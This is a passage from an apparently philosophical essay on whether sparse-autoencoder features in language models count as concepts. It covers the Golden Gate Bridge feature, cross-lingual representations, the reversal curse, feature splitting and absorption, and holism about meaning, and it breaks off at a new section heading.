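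Allen's question about the vervets also arises for features unless we have an account of what fixes reference. Beckmann and Queloz accept that the Golden Gate Bridge feature may respond weakly to similar bridges and to other San Francisco landmarks. It could be described as a slightly unreliable tracker of the bridge, or as a reliable tracker of something broader, of which the bridge is the best example. They choose the first description because the feature responds most strongly only when the input is about the bridge. For Millikan, this would be good but not conclusive evidence, because what a tracker is for depends on how it came to exist as well as on what activates it.

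## Does one feature respond to one thing across its many descriptions?

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known candidate for a feature that responds to one thing across its many descriptions is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It came from the largest of their three dictionaries. Anthropic has since replaced the model several times, but philosophers still base arguments on this feature.

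Nearly all the passages that activated the feature most strongly referred to the bridge. The feature activated more weakly on passages about other monuments, tourist attractions and similar bridges. Claude 3 Opus rated how well such passages fitted the proposed description. It rated those with strong activations as clear matches and gave lower scores as the activations weakened. Templeton and colleagues considered several reasons for the drop. The feature's strength may reflect how likely the text is to be about the bridge, or the feature may respond to everything related to the bridge, and most strongly to the bridge itself. The autoencoder may also have separated neighbouring features badly, or other features may have interfered.

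The researchers then gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in brackets. In every language, this feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned its directions from text alone.

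Beckmann and Queloz write that the feature also responds to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". However, all five text passages that Templeton and colleagues print to illustrate the feature contain the words "Golden Gate", and an encyclopedia article normally names its subject in the first sentence. These passages are good evidence that the feature responds to the bridge's names in different languages, but weak evidence that it responds to descriptions that leave the name out. The pictures are better evidence of that, because a photograph of the bridge usually doesn't contain its name.

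When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge and described its orange colour and suspension cables. Anthropic let the public talk to the altered model for a while as Golden Gate Claude, and it brought conversations on any subject back to the bridge. The researchers had labelled the feature by looking only at what activates it, so its effect on unrelated conversations is independent support for the label. But ordinary text never activates the feature this strongly, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on it when somebody merely mentions the bridge.

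### Two error rates

A feature for the bridge can fail to fire (become active) when a text mentions the bridge, or it can fire when the text doesn't mention it. Sensitivity is the share of mentions on which the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for how reliably the bridge is present when the feature fires. If a topic is rare, a feature for it can do very well on a small test and still be wrong most of the times it fires.

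Suppose a topic comes up in 1 of every 100,000 passages, and a feature fires on 90 per cent of those passages and on 1 in 10,000 of the others. Among 10 million passages, 100 are about the topic, and the feature fires on 90 of them. It also fires on about 1,000 of the other 9,999,900, so only about 8 per cent of its firings are correct. Yet a researcher who tested the feature on 100 passages about the topic and 100 others would probably see about 90 correct firings and no false ones. For 90 per cent of its firings to be correct, the feature could fire on only about one in a million of the other passages.

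Templeton and colleagues avoided this problem because they graded firings drawn from the large body of text on which they had trained the autoencoder, where the bridge is a rare topic. Their results also show that strong firings are more reliable than weak ones, but a researcher who ignores weak firings will miss more mentions. Suppose a higher threshold in the example eliminated a third of the correct firings and all but 5 of the false ones. The feature would then be right in 60 of 65 firings, about 92 per cent, but would miss 40 of the 100 passages about the topic.

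Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of texts about the bridge, chosen without regard to the feature, and such samples are difficult to produce. When a feature does not activate, it is also unclear whether the feature fails to detect the topic or the researchers have described the feature too broadly. Templeton and colleagues offered the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check.

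This gap matters for the argument about same-tracking, because uniting many descriptions depends on sensitivity. A feature that responded only to the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" would almost always fire on text about the bridge, but it would miss every other description of it.

Many things have no known feature to test. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. A larger dictionary might contain the rest. A model can also represent a thing by combining broader features. The researchers point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State would together pick out New York City.

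### One state for several languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied words for kinds of things, such as books and lemons, without looking for individual features. They used activation patching, which means copying an activation vector from one run of a model into another and observing how the output changes.

Researchers gave Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, a prompt with five German words and their Italian translations, followed by the German word for "book". A second prompt had French words with Chinese translations, followed by the French word for "lemon". The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the first prompt into the same position in the second. When they did this in any of the first twelve of the model's 32 layers, the model still answered with the Chinese word for "lemon". Copying the vector in the next few layers changed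 the answer to the Italian word for "lemon", and copying it in later layers changed the answer to the Italian word for "book". The output language is therefore determined in earlier layers than the thing to be named, and for a few layers the researchers could change the language without changing the thing named.

Two designs would produce this pattern. The model might have one state for books, which it combines with a separate marker for the language. Or it might have one state for books in German, another for books in Dutch and so on, with a separate mechanism for translating each into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by averaging the vectors for the same word in different languages. Suppose the vector is (3, 1) for the German word and (3, −1) for the Dutch word, where the first number represents books and the second represents the language. The average is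 (3, 0), which still represents books. If the two languages had unrelated states, such as (3, 0) and (0, 3), the average would be (1.5, 1.5), which matches neither.

Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for a word across prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and used the result to replace the vectors for a different word in the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model gave the Chinese translation of the first word with high probability, higher than when the vectors came from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement. They found the same improvement from averaging across languages in other models, including the much larger Llama 2 70B. They also inserted averaged vectors into a prompt that asked for a definition, and Llama 2 7B wrote definitions about as good as, or better than, those it wrote when given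 the word itself.

This is strong evidence that, at least for simple words like "book", the model has a representation that does not depend on the language. Dumas and colleagues did not test words like the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, which many languages have no single word for. They also moved whole activation vectors, so the shared representation could be one feature or many.

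Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each time, the same core features for smallness and for opposites became active, and these activated features for largeness. Other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the smallness features with features for heat taken from an English prompt, the model gave an opposite of "hot" in the language of the original prompt. The overlap in features between languages was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

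Many of the shared features still had stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages. This could mean that the model translates everything into English, but that would make little difference for same-tracking. A German speaker who always thought of the English word "lemon" on seeing a lemon or hearing *Zitrone* would still have one state for lemons.

However, a feature shared by several languages need not represent the thing being described. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, gave a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, descriptions of categories such as "author" from several formal vocabularies for describing conferences. The descriptions were in English and in translation. They kept only the features that were active in both languages and averaged their activations. If these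 features capture meaning, categories for the same thing in different vocabularies should have similar features. With short descriptions, the correlation between feature similarity and a reference list of matching categories was 0.09 for English alone, 0.39 for English with French, and 0.33 for English with Chinese.

But for one description of "author", three features remained after the comparison with Chinese. Their automatic labels concerned the token "Sant", the token "N" and numerical output, none of which has an obvious connection with authors. The labels may be wrong, and the reference list had only 174 matches. Still, the result shows that features can carry useful information about a kind across languages even when none of them is recognisable as the feature for that kind.

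### Eyes in drawings and errors in code

People recognise eyes in a cartoon as readily as in a photograph. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) looked for something similar in language models. They had Claude draw smiling faces in ASCII art, which builds pictures out of keyboard characters, and in SVG, code that tells a computer which shapes to draw. They removed any comments that identified the drawing or its parts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature that responds to prose about eyes in several languages was also active on the characters and circles that formed the eyes.

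The feature depended on context, so it wasn't simply detecting @ signs or circles. An @ sign activated it only after earlier lines had outlined a head, and a circle activated it only after another circle representing the face. When the researchers moved the eyes before the face in the text, the feature no longer activated, because a model's state at one token can't depend on later tokens.

Similar features in the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes fired in the wrong place. In a drawing of a dog, the eye feature was also active on the ears and nose. After the researchers moved the lines for the mouth away from the eyes, a mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar. These features might track broader categories, such as roundish parts of an animal. On Millikan's view, the responses could equally be mistakes about eyes and mouths, like her mother's mistake about Uncle Albert.

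Tarng and colleagues also changed the model's drawings by steering. The most effective features were those that make a particular word more probable, such as "smile". As they lowered the "smile" feature, the mouth in the drawing went from a smile to a straight line and then to a frown. Features that respond to the thing itself in the input were less effective. Recognising smiles and producing them may therefore depend on partly different features. If so, the closest analogue of a single concept would be a group of features. Tarng and colleagues present all this work as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

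A feature that responds to eyes in a few drawings also doesn't make a model good at recognising drawings in general. In *ASCIIEval*, a test of identifying ASCII drawings, commercial models given the drawings as text got more than 70 per cent right in some categories, and GPT-5 scored highest.

Templeton and colleagues had earlier found a feature for something more abstract, programming errors. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs. When the researchers increased the feature's activation on correct code, the model produced an error message for an error that wasn't there. When they decreased it on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the error. The mistakes that activated the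 feature have little in common as text, so this is a good example of one internal state responding to something that appears in many forms. But the researchers did not establish that the feature covers every kind of error, and they suspect that the model has many features for different kinds.

### Retrieving facts about Michael Jordan

A state that unites descriptions of a person is of little use unless it leads to information about that person. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced how Gemma 2 retrieves such information in *Do I Know This Entity?* and found a process like the one earlier researchers described in other models. Suppose a user asks which sport Michael Jordan played. Attention in the early layers combines the parts of the name at its last token, "Jordan". Attention in later layers extracts an attribute, in this case basketball, from the vector at that token and copies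 it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

In Millikan's terms, the first stage resembles recognising a person, and the second resembles using what one knows about him. The first can happen without the second, since a model can process a name without having anything to retrieve. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that distinguish names the model knows facts about from names it doesn't. They asked the model about named basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if it got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that, for all four types, were active on most names in one group and on few in the other.

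The researchers found such features in the middle layers. A known-name feature was active on LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and an unknown-name feature was active on Wilson Brown, a made-up player, and *20 Angry Men*, a made-up film. When they raised the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. They could also make it decline a question about a famous player. The unknown-name feature weakens the later layers' attention to the name, which disrupts retrieval. Raising the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown.

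These features respond to whether the model can recall facts about a name, not to any particular person or film. The unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", which a human reader would probably take as a typo for the athlete's name. The finding does not show whether a feature for Jordan himself was also active. If it was not, the model failed to link a slightly misspelled name to him.

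Researchers at Anthropic found a related process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for Michael Jordan help suppress other features that would make the model decline to answer. A familiar name can have this effect even when the model lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised his name and credited him with a famous paper that he did not write.

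### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often fail to do this. They gave GPT-3 further training on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The name always came first in 30 of the facts, and the description always came first in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third set of facts appeared in both orders, to teach the model that such facts can be reversed.

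When the description had come before the name in training, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the right name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but answered only 0.1 per cent of the reversed questions correctly. When the name had come first, it scored 50.0 per cent in the trained order and 0.0 per cent in reverse. Given a description that had always followed the name, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same data.

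Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified a parent 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33 per cent of the time. For instance, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This experiment was less well controlled than the one with invented facts, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI might also have trained it to withhold information about private people, although earlier Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry. The Tom Cruise example has since become famous, so a newer model may answer it correctly only because its training data describes the experiment.

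The failure affects what models learn in training, but GPT-4 can easily infer that B is A when the prompt states that A is B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traces part of the cause to the training objective. When the training text gives the name first, learning to predict each token from the preceding ones trains the model to produce the description from the name, but not the reverse.

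Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to the fact that most facts are rare in the training text, and a rare fact may appear in only one order. They improved performance on reversed questions by training models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed, keeping chosen phrases such as names intact.

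Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested another remedy, in which the model learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a sentence and so must sometimes supply the name from the description. They tested it on BERT-Large, an older model that uses the words on both sides of a blank, and Gemma 3 4B, which reads only from left to right and needed an adapted version of the task. Both models learned invented facts about celebrities in one order and then answered reversed questions. BERT-Large got 86.4 per cent right and Gemma 45 per cent, while ordinary training left the score near zero. Both models also scored zero when the researchers never blanked out the names, because training then never required them to produce a name from a description.

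Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined whether the improved models stored each fact once or separately for each direction. For each fact, they compared the internal state from which a model produces the missing name with the one from which it produces the missing description. The two states remained far apart. They also used a linear probe to look for a consistent shift from the forward state to the reverse one, as in the example of "king" and "queen", but found none that set reversals apart from all other pairs of facts. They conclude that both models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though a more complicated connection between them remains possible.

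### Redundancy or a missing connection?

The reversal curse resembles what Millikan calls redundancy, in which one thinker has two concepts of the same thing. GPT-3 learned that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" but could not name her when asked who directed it. Johnny similarly learns something about Cicero but does not apply it to Tully.

But redundancy requires two stores of information. GPT-3 may have had only one, about Barrington, and failed to recognise Barrington from a description of the director. Millikan would then place the fault in the unitracker, the mechanism that recognises a thing by its signs. Similarly, a person may recognise a neighbour's face but not her voice on the telephone, without having two concepts of her.

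The questions about celebrities' parents are even weaker evidence of redundancy, because Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, are two people. GPT-4 could have had a single concept of each, but a poor conception of Pfeiffer that didn't link her to her son.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found the most direct evidence of duplication, but their models appear to duplicate facts. A model could store "Barrington directed the work" and "the work's director was Barrington" separately, yet use a single representation of Barrington in both. The two states also lead to different answers, which could explain why they differ. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that the states need not be identical, but they would expect a unified representation to bring them closer together than the states of unrelated facts. That is a reasonable test of whether a model unifies a fact, but it does not show whether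 the model uses one representation of a person across different facts.

Millikan's yogurt example suggests a better test. Researchers could teach a model that Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", putting her name first in some sentences and the title first in others. In separate texts, they could teach it that Barrington lives in Oslo and that the director of "A Journey Through Time" collects clocks. They would then ask what Barrington collects and where the director lives, without letting the model reason in writing. If it could answer only questions that matched its training texts, such as where Barrington lives, it would have two stores of information about one woman, despite having learned that she is the director. If it could also answer the new questions, it would have combined the facts, however it stored them.

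### Namesakes

Equivocation is the opposite fault, in which one concept collects information about two things. For example, Michael Jordan is the name of both the basketball player and a well-known machine-learning researcher. If a text begins "Michael Jordan proved", the model's state at "Jordan" is the same whichever man the writer means, because it cannot depend on later words. This alone is not equivocation, since a person who has heard only the name does not know which man it refers to either. It would be equivocation if the later words did not lead the model to the facts about the right man.

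The process that Ferrando and colleagues describe gives some reason to expect a model to confuse two people with the same name when one is much more famous. A question about an accountant called Michael Jordan would probably activate the known-name feature, because the name is familiar, and the model might then retrieve facts about basketball. Ferrando and colleagues designed their dataset to separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, not two people with the same name, so it doesn't test this prediction. The mistake about Karpathy is different, because a model can credit a man with somebody else's paper due to a false belief about him, without having merged the two people.

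A wrong answer about the accountant would not be enough to show equivocation either. A model with a separate concept of each man could still retrieve the wrong one, as a parent can call one twin by the other's name. If the model has merged them, new information about one should affect its answers about the other even when the context makes clear who is meant. Researchers could train a model on text saying that the machine-learning researcher has won a prize, and then ask which prizes the former Chicago Bulls player has won. If the model kept listing the researcher's prize among the player's, it would be storing information about two men as if they were one.

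## Are the features in the model, or made by the tools that find them?

A feature can be one of a model's concepts only if it belongs to the model. Most of the best-known features came from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a dictionary. Training an autoencoder always yields some dictionary, whether or not the model uses those directions. Researchers have found several ways the dictionary can mislead.

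### Splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, a feature from the smaller dictionary often splits into several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "math" feature that splits into "algebra" and "geometry". For Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary of 1 million directions had one feature for San Francisco, the dictionary of 4 million had two, and the dictionary of 34 million had eleven.

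The number of San Francisco features therefore depends on the size of the dictionary the researchers trained. This is not a problem in itself, because a person can have a concept of mathematics as well as one of algebra, and a larger dictionary may be like a more detailed map. The narrower features also lie close together in activation space, which suggests that the model has a region for San Francisco, even if the way that region is divided into features depends on the autoencoder.

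A larger dictionary can hide concepts. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a small dictionary with features for circles, squares, red, blue and green. A larger one might instead have six features, one for each combination, such as "blue square". A researcher who saw only the larger dictionary might conclude that the model has no representation of blue.

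The training loss explains why an autoencoder would do this. Suppose that blue and square have directions of length one, at right angles to each other. Using both at full strength adds a penalty of 2λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Their sum has length √2, so a single "blue square" direction can reconstruct the vector equally well with a penalty of about 1.41λ. A large dictionary has room for such combinations, so the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by learning them.

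Grindrod also describes an argument by Leask and colleagues (2025) that no dictionary size gives the correct set of features. Small dictionaries lack features that would improve their reconstructions, and researchers can break down some features in large dictionaries into features from smaller dictionaries. Grindrod considers the argument preliminary because it relies on only two autoencoders.

### Absorption

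A general feature can also fail to activate in some cases because a narrower feature activates instead, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption. They studied it in Gemma 2 2B with a task that has known answers, naming the first letter of a word. One feature in the third layer seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of activations that are correct, was 0.81 out of 1. But the feature did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell the word.

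A feature for the word "short" was active instead. It pointed slightly in the "starts with S" direction and was about five times as active as the general feature normally was, so it contributed about as much of that direction as the general feature normally did. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S over other letters. Once the researchers had removed the part of the feature that pointed towards "starts with S", switching it off had no significant effect.

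As with the blue square, the word "short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder is penalized less for using one direction that combines the two properties than for using two separate directions. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the autoencoder's version of the general feature did not activate when the narrower one was present.

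They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that used fewer directions at a time. Their count is probably too low, because they counted a case only when every feature for the letter was inactive and one other feature had a much larger effect than the rest.

However, absorption is a fault in the autoencoder's description of the model. A linear probe could still detect "starts with S" in the model's activation vector for "short", and the model used that information. Similarly, if a dictionary's feature for a bridge does not activate on some description of it, the model may still have recognised the bridge. To find out, researchers would need a probe or an intervention that does not depend on the dictionary.

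Engineers are also trying to fix the dictionaries. Grindrod describes a design by Bussmann and colleagues, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested groups of features and requires the smaller groups to reconstruct the vectors on their own. This favours general features and reduces both absorption and the merging of properties like blue and square.

### Different runs and random models

Training an autoencoder starts from random values, and researchers have found that separate runs on the same data can learn different features. One harmless explanation is that the model has more features than the autoencoder can represent, so each run finds a different selection. A more troubling one is that the runs divide the same activity in incompatible ways, for example into "blue" and "square" in one run and "blue square" in another. At most one of those divisions could be the model's own. A feature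 that reappears in many runs is therefore better evidence about the model than one from a single run.

Even a feature with a convincing label may not reflect anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features, then tried to judge from each description whether the researchers had marked the right words in a passage.

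In many settings, the descriptions of features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models than for the largest. In a control condition, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance.

A model with random weights has learned nothing, but it still receives the same vector each time a given token appears. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction that is active on the word "coffee" and little else, and such a feature is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens.

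These results show that a good interpretability score does not establish that a feature reflects learning. Other kinds of evidence are less affected. There is no reason to expect a single direction in a model with random weights to respond to a bridge's English name, its Korean name and a photograph of it. Such a model also cannot produce sensible text, so raising one of its features could not make it write sensibly about the bridge.

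Another test is whether features that are active together also point in similar directions. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active within the same stretch of 256 tokens. They grouped the features by how often they occurred together, without using their directions. Features in the same group did tend to point in similar directions, and features for mathematics and computer code formed a distinct cluster. On two measures, the match between groups and directions was 954 and 74 standard deviations above chance.

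The result makes it very unlikely that the directions are arbitrary. But the comparisons used shuffled labels and random directions, so they can't separate what the model has learned from patterns already in the text. Li and colleagues also looked for finer structure, such as the same step from each country to its capital, and at first found mostly noise among the autoencoder's features. In the model's own activation vectors, such steps became clearer after they removed irrelevant dimensions, including one that mainly reflected word length.

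### The coffee feature that fires on coffins

Researchers choose which features to publicise, so the famous ones may not be typical. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results using Llama 3.1 8B. They used public dictionaries of about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, with labels written by another AI model.

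Some features matched their labels as well as the famous examples did, both in what activated them and in how they affected the output. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers increased its activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Features for regret, hypothetical statements and lists also matched their labels in both respects.

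Other features did not match their labels:

| Layer | Label (shortened) | What activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | coffee | the token "coff", including in "coffin" |
| 18 | Morocco | the letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| 18 | exposure to hazards or influential experiences | the word "exposure", even in photography |
| 18 | drinks, particularly wine and coffee | words after "cup of" or "drank", even "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
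| 15 | climate change | more than 96 per cent of all tokens |

The feature behind the paper's title does influence the model. When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The mistake is in the label, because the feature groups words with similar spellings. That grouping may help the model produce text, but coffee and coffins have nothing else in common, so the feature does not track coffee in Millikan's sense.

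Labels also failed to distinguish similar features. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label. The feature with the matching label responded more strongly than the other four in only two of the five sets. This could be a case of splitting in which the labels describe differences that aren't there.

Ronge and colleagues chose examples to show that label failures are easy to find, but did not measure how often they occur. They complain that published work tends to display the most successful features without making clear what proportion are poor. Their model and dictionaries were also much smaller than those in Anthropic's study, where labels may fail at a different rate. To estimate the rate for any dictionary, researchers would have to draw features at random and test each label on texts chosen without looking at what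 activates the feature.

The successful coffee feature shows that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is not unique. But both are selected examples, so a philosopher can't infer from them what a typical feature of a language model is like.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Better training and labelling might correct many of these faults. If the strong feature hypothesis is true, a good enough dictionary would describe the model completely, because the model's computation would consist wholly of discrete features, each with its own direction and a meaning that people can state. The evidence for the linear representation hypothesis supports only the weaker claim that models represent many things with directions. More examples of such directions would not show that models use nothing else.

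One difficulty is that there is no obvious list of simple things for a model to represent. A model might have one feature for dogs, one for each breed, or both. A larger dictionary does not settle which is right. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation vector it was trained on would reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything about how the model works.

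Another difficulty is that a computation can use a state that doesn't correspond to anything outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count of the repetitions, and the count may not appear in the program's input or output. If a model has states like this, researchers will not understand them by reading the passages that activate them, and would have to work out how the rest of the model uses them. The meaning of a more ordinary feature may also depend on its use, and could differ between parts of the computation.

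The hypothesis also assumes that a model explicitly represents everything it knows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that knowledge can be tacit, existing only in how a system is disposed to behave. Suppose a chess program looks up a rule about how knights move. Something in the program must apply the rule, and if that meant looking up a second rule, something would have to apply that rule too. At some point, the program must act correctly without looking up a rule. It could do so from the start, with no internal state that stands for the rule about knights.

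This is another possible reason why Anthropic's researchers found no feature for some of the London boroughs that Claude 3 Sonnet could name. The model might produce some of the names through many small associations, with no state dedicated to each borough. It could then name those boroughs without having a concept of each one. So if the strong hypothesis is false, concepts may explain less of what a model can do, but the model could still have many of them.

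### Curves and combinations

Even an explicit representation need not be a single direction. Li and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues, who found groups of autoencoder features that together seem to reconstruct one multidimensional feature.

If a model placed the days of the week evenly around a circle, it could use the same rotation to find "three days later" from any starting day. An autoencoder might represent the circle with seven separate directions, and researchers might label each one correctly, but the list of labelled directions would leave out the order of the days. Years, colours and sizes could similarly form curves or surfaces on which the points in between also have meaning.

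This is a problem for the claim that every concept is a direction, but not for the claim that models have concepts. A concept could be a point on a curve or a region of activation space. Researchers would need tools that can find these curves and regions and move the model's state within them, since increasing the activation along a single direction might push the state off the curve.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) raises a different problem for the idea that an activation vector is a sum of concepts. "The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" involve the same concepts, so adding up a vector for each concept gives both the same total. Zhang and McCoy propose that models bind each item to its role before adding.

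To see how this works, let the vector for the actor be (1, 0) and the vector for the chef be (0, 1), and use the same two vectors for the roles of subject and object. Binding multiplies every number in the item's vector by every number in the role's vector and arranges the results in a grid:

actor as subject + chef as object = [1 0; 0 1]

chef as subject + actor as object = [0 1; 1 0]

The semicolon separates the rows. The two sentences now have different representations, whereas the plain sum of actor and chef is (1, 1) for both.

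Zhang and McCoy fitted representations of this kind to the activation vectors that three language models produced for simple sentences, and the fitted representations accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation. They also argue mathematically that linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching would work on vectors with this structure. If so, the success of these tools does not show that a model's state is a plain sum of features. For example, an autoencoder might find one direction for the chef as subject and another for the chef as object, even though the model builds both from one vector for the chef.

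### Do features undermine holism?

Features also bear on an older dispute about meaning. According to holism, a word's meaning depends on its relations to all, or at least many, of the other words in the language. Language models seem to work holistically, since they place words with similar meanings near one another in a space whose dimensions have no obvious meaning of their own. Grindrod and two co-authors argued that the network of similarities in such a space is what matters. On this view, the closeness of "king" to "queen" and "prince" is meaningful, but its position alone is not. Two models with quite different spaces can then represent the same meaning if "king" has the same neighbours in both.

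Perhaps the vector for "king" gets its meaning from the features that make it up, such as masculine, royal and leader, rather than from its relations to other words. Meanings would then be built from a stock of basic parts, much as the definition theory of concepts would suggest. Grindrod asks whether the features that autoencoders find could be such parts.

Grindrod argues that features don't count as parts of a meaning just because an autoencoder can rebuild each activation vector out of them. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, and the person can reassemble the words from a stock of columns, but a column is not part of what a word means.

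The features themselves also look unsuitable as basic ingredients of meaning. Grindrod examined which features of a small one-layer model were active on "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth", from the first paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, and found four that contributed noticeably. The most active one responds to forms of the word "grow". The others respond to words ending in "-ing", words associated with the first person and verbs about the body. Most of the contribution comes from the feature for "grow", so the analysis hardly breaks the meaning down. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean. A random sample of 25 features from Gemma 2 2B included features for salt, air conditioning, sports injuries and a programming keyword.

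Feature splitting makes the proposal even less plausible. A dictionary with 34 million features has far more entries than a language has words, so the autoencoder doesn't have to find a small set of shared parts. Absorption and combined features like "blue square" also show that using few features at a time does not reliably identify which meanings are basic.

Grindrod concludes that features do not undermine holism. He treats them as additional members of the network, meaningful units at the same level as words. Like words, features lie nearer to one another when their meanings are similar. He claims only that language models suggest this holist picture of meaning, not that it is the correct theory for human languages.

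Grindrod's answer requires the features to be countable. Between any two directions there is a third, so if every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many features and no list of points to connect in a network. He replies that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. This is convincing for that example, but less so for sizes or colours, where the points in between can be meaningful. He accepts that some meanings, such as that of "tall", vary continuously.

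The condition may also be stronger than holism needs. Shades of colour form a continuous range, yet each shade has definite similarities to the others. A holist could accept a continuous space of meanings and give up only the idea that meanings are separate points in a network. The greater threat to Grindrod's view would be a better autoencoder that found a small set of general features from which most word meanings could be built. He looked for signs of such a set in a sample from a Matryoshka autoencoder and found features for mathematical notation, database terms and the verb "to be", which are still far from a set of basic meanings.

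### Claims that need a unique inventory

Some claims about a model's concepts depend on one correct list of its features. Counting dictionary entries can't establish how many concepts a model has, because the count changes with the size of the dictionary. A missing entry doesn't establish that the model lacks the concept, either. The claim that word meanings are composed of features also requires the entries on the list to be basic, not just useful for reconstruction.

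Other claims require only that researchers can identify a state in the model and change it. Researchers made Llama 2 produce the Chinese word for "book" by averaging activation vectors from several languages, without using a dictionary of features. The evidence that Gemma represents the first letter of "short" comes from a probe and an intervention, so it holds even though the autoencoder described that representation badly. A model's representation of San Francisco can be real whether a dictionary divides it into two features or eleven, just as a mountain range is real even if people disagree about how many peaks it has.

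Beckmann and Queloz describe conceptual understanding in terms of features as directions, but their argument from same-tracking doesn't require features to be directions. The state that unites the descriptions of a thing could be a group of split features or a curved region. The argument does require evidence that the same state, however researchers mark its boundaries, is active each time the model processes one of those descriptions.

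That evidence matters most when we apply Millikan's distinction between having one concept and having two. If a dictionary has one feature for Cicero and another for Tully, the model may have two concepts of the same man, or the autoencoder may have split a single concept. We can't determine which from the dictionary alone, but we could with a test of shared information, like the one about Daphne Barrington.

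## When does a feature represent something rather than merely correlate with it?

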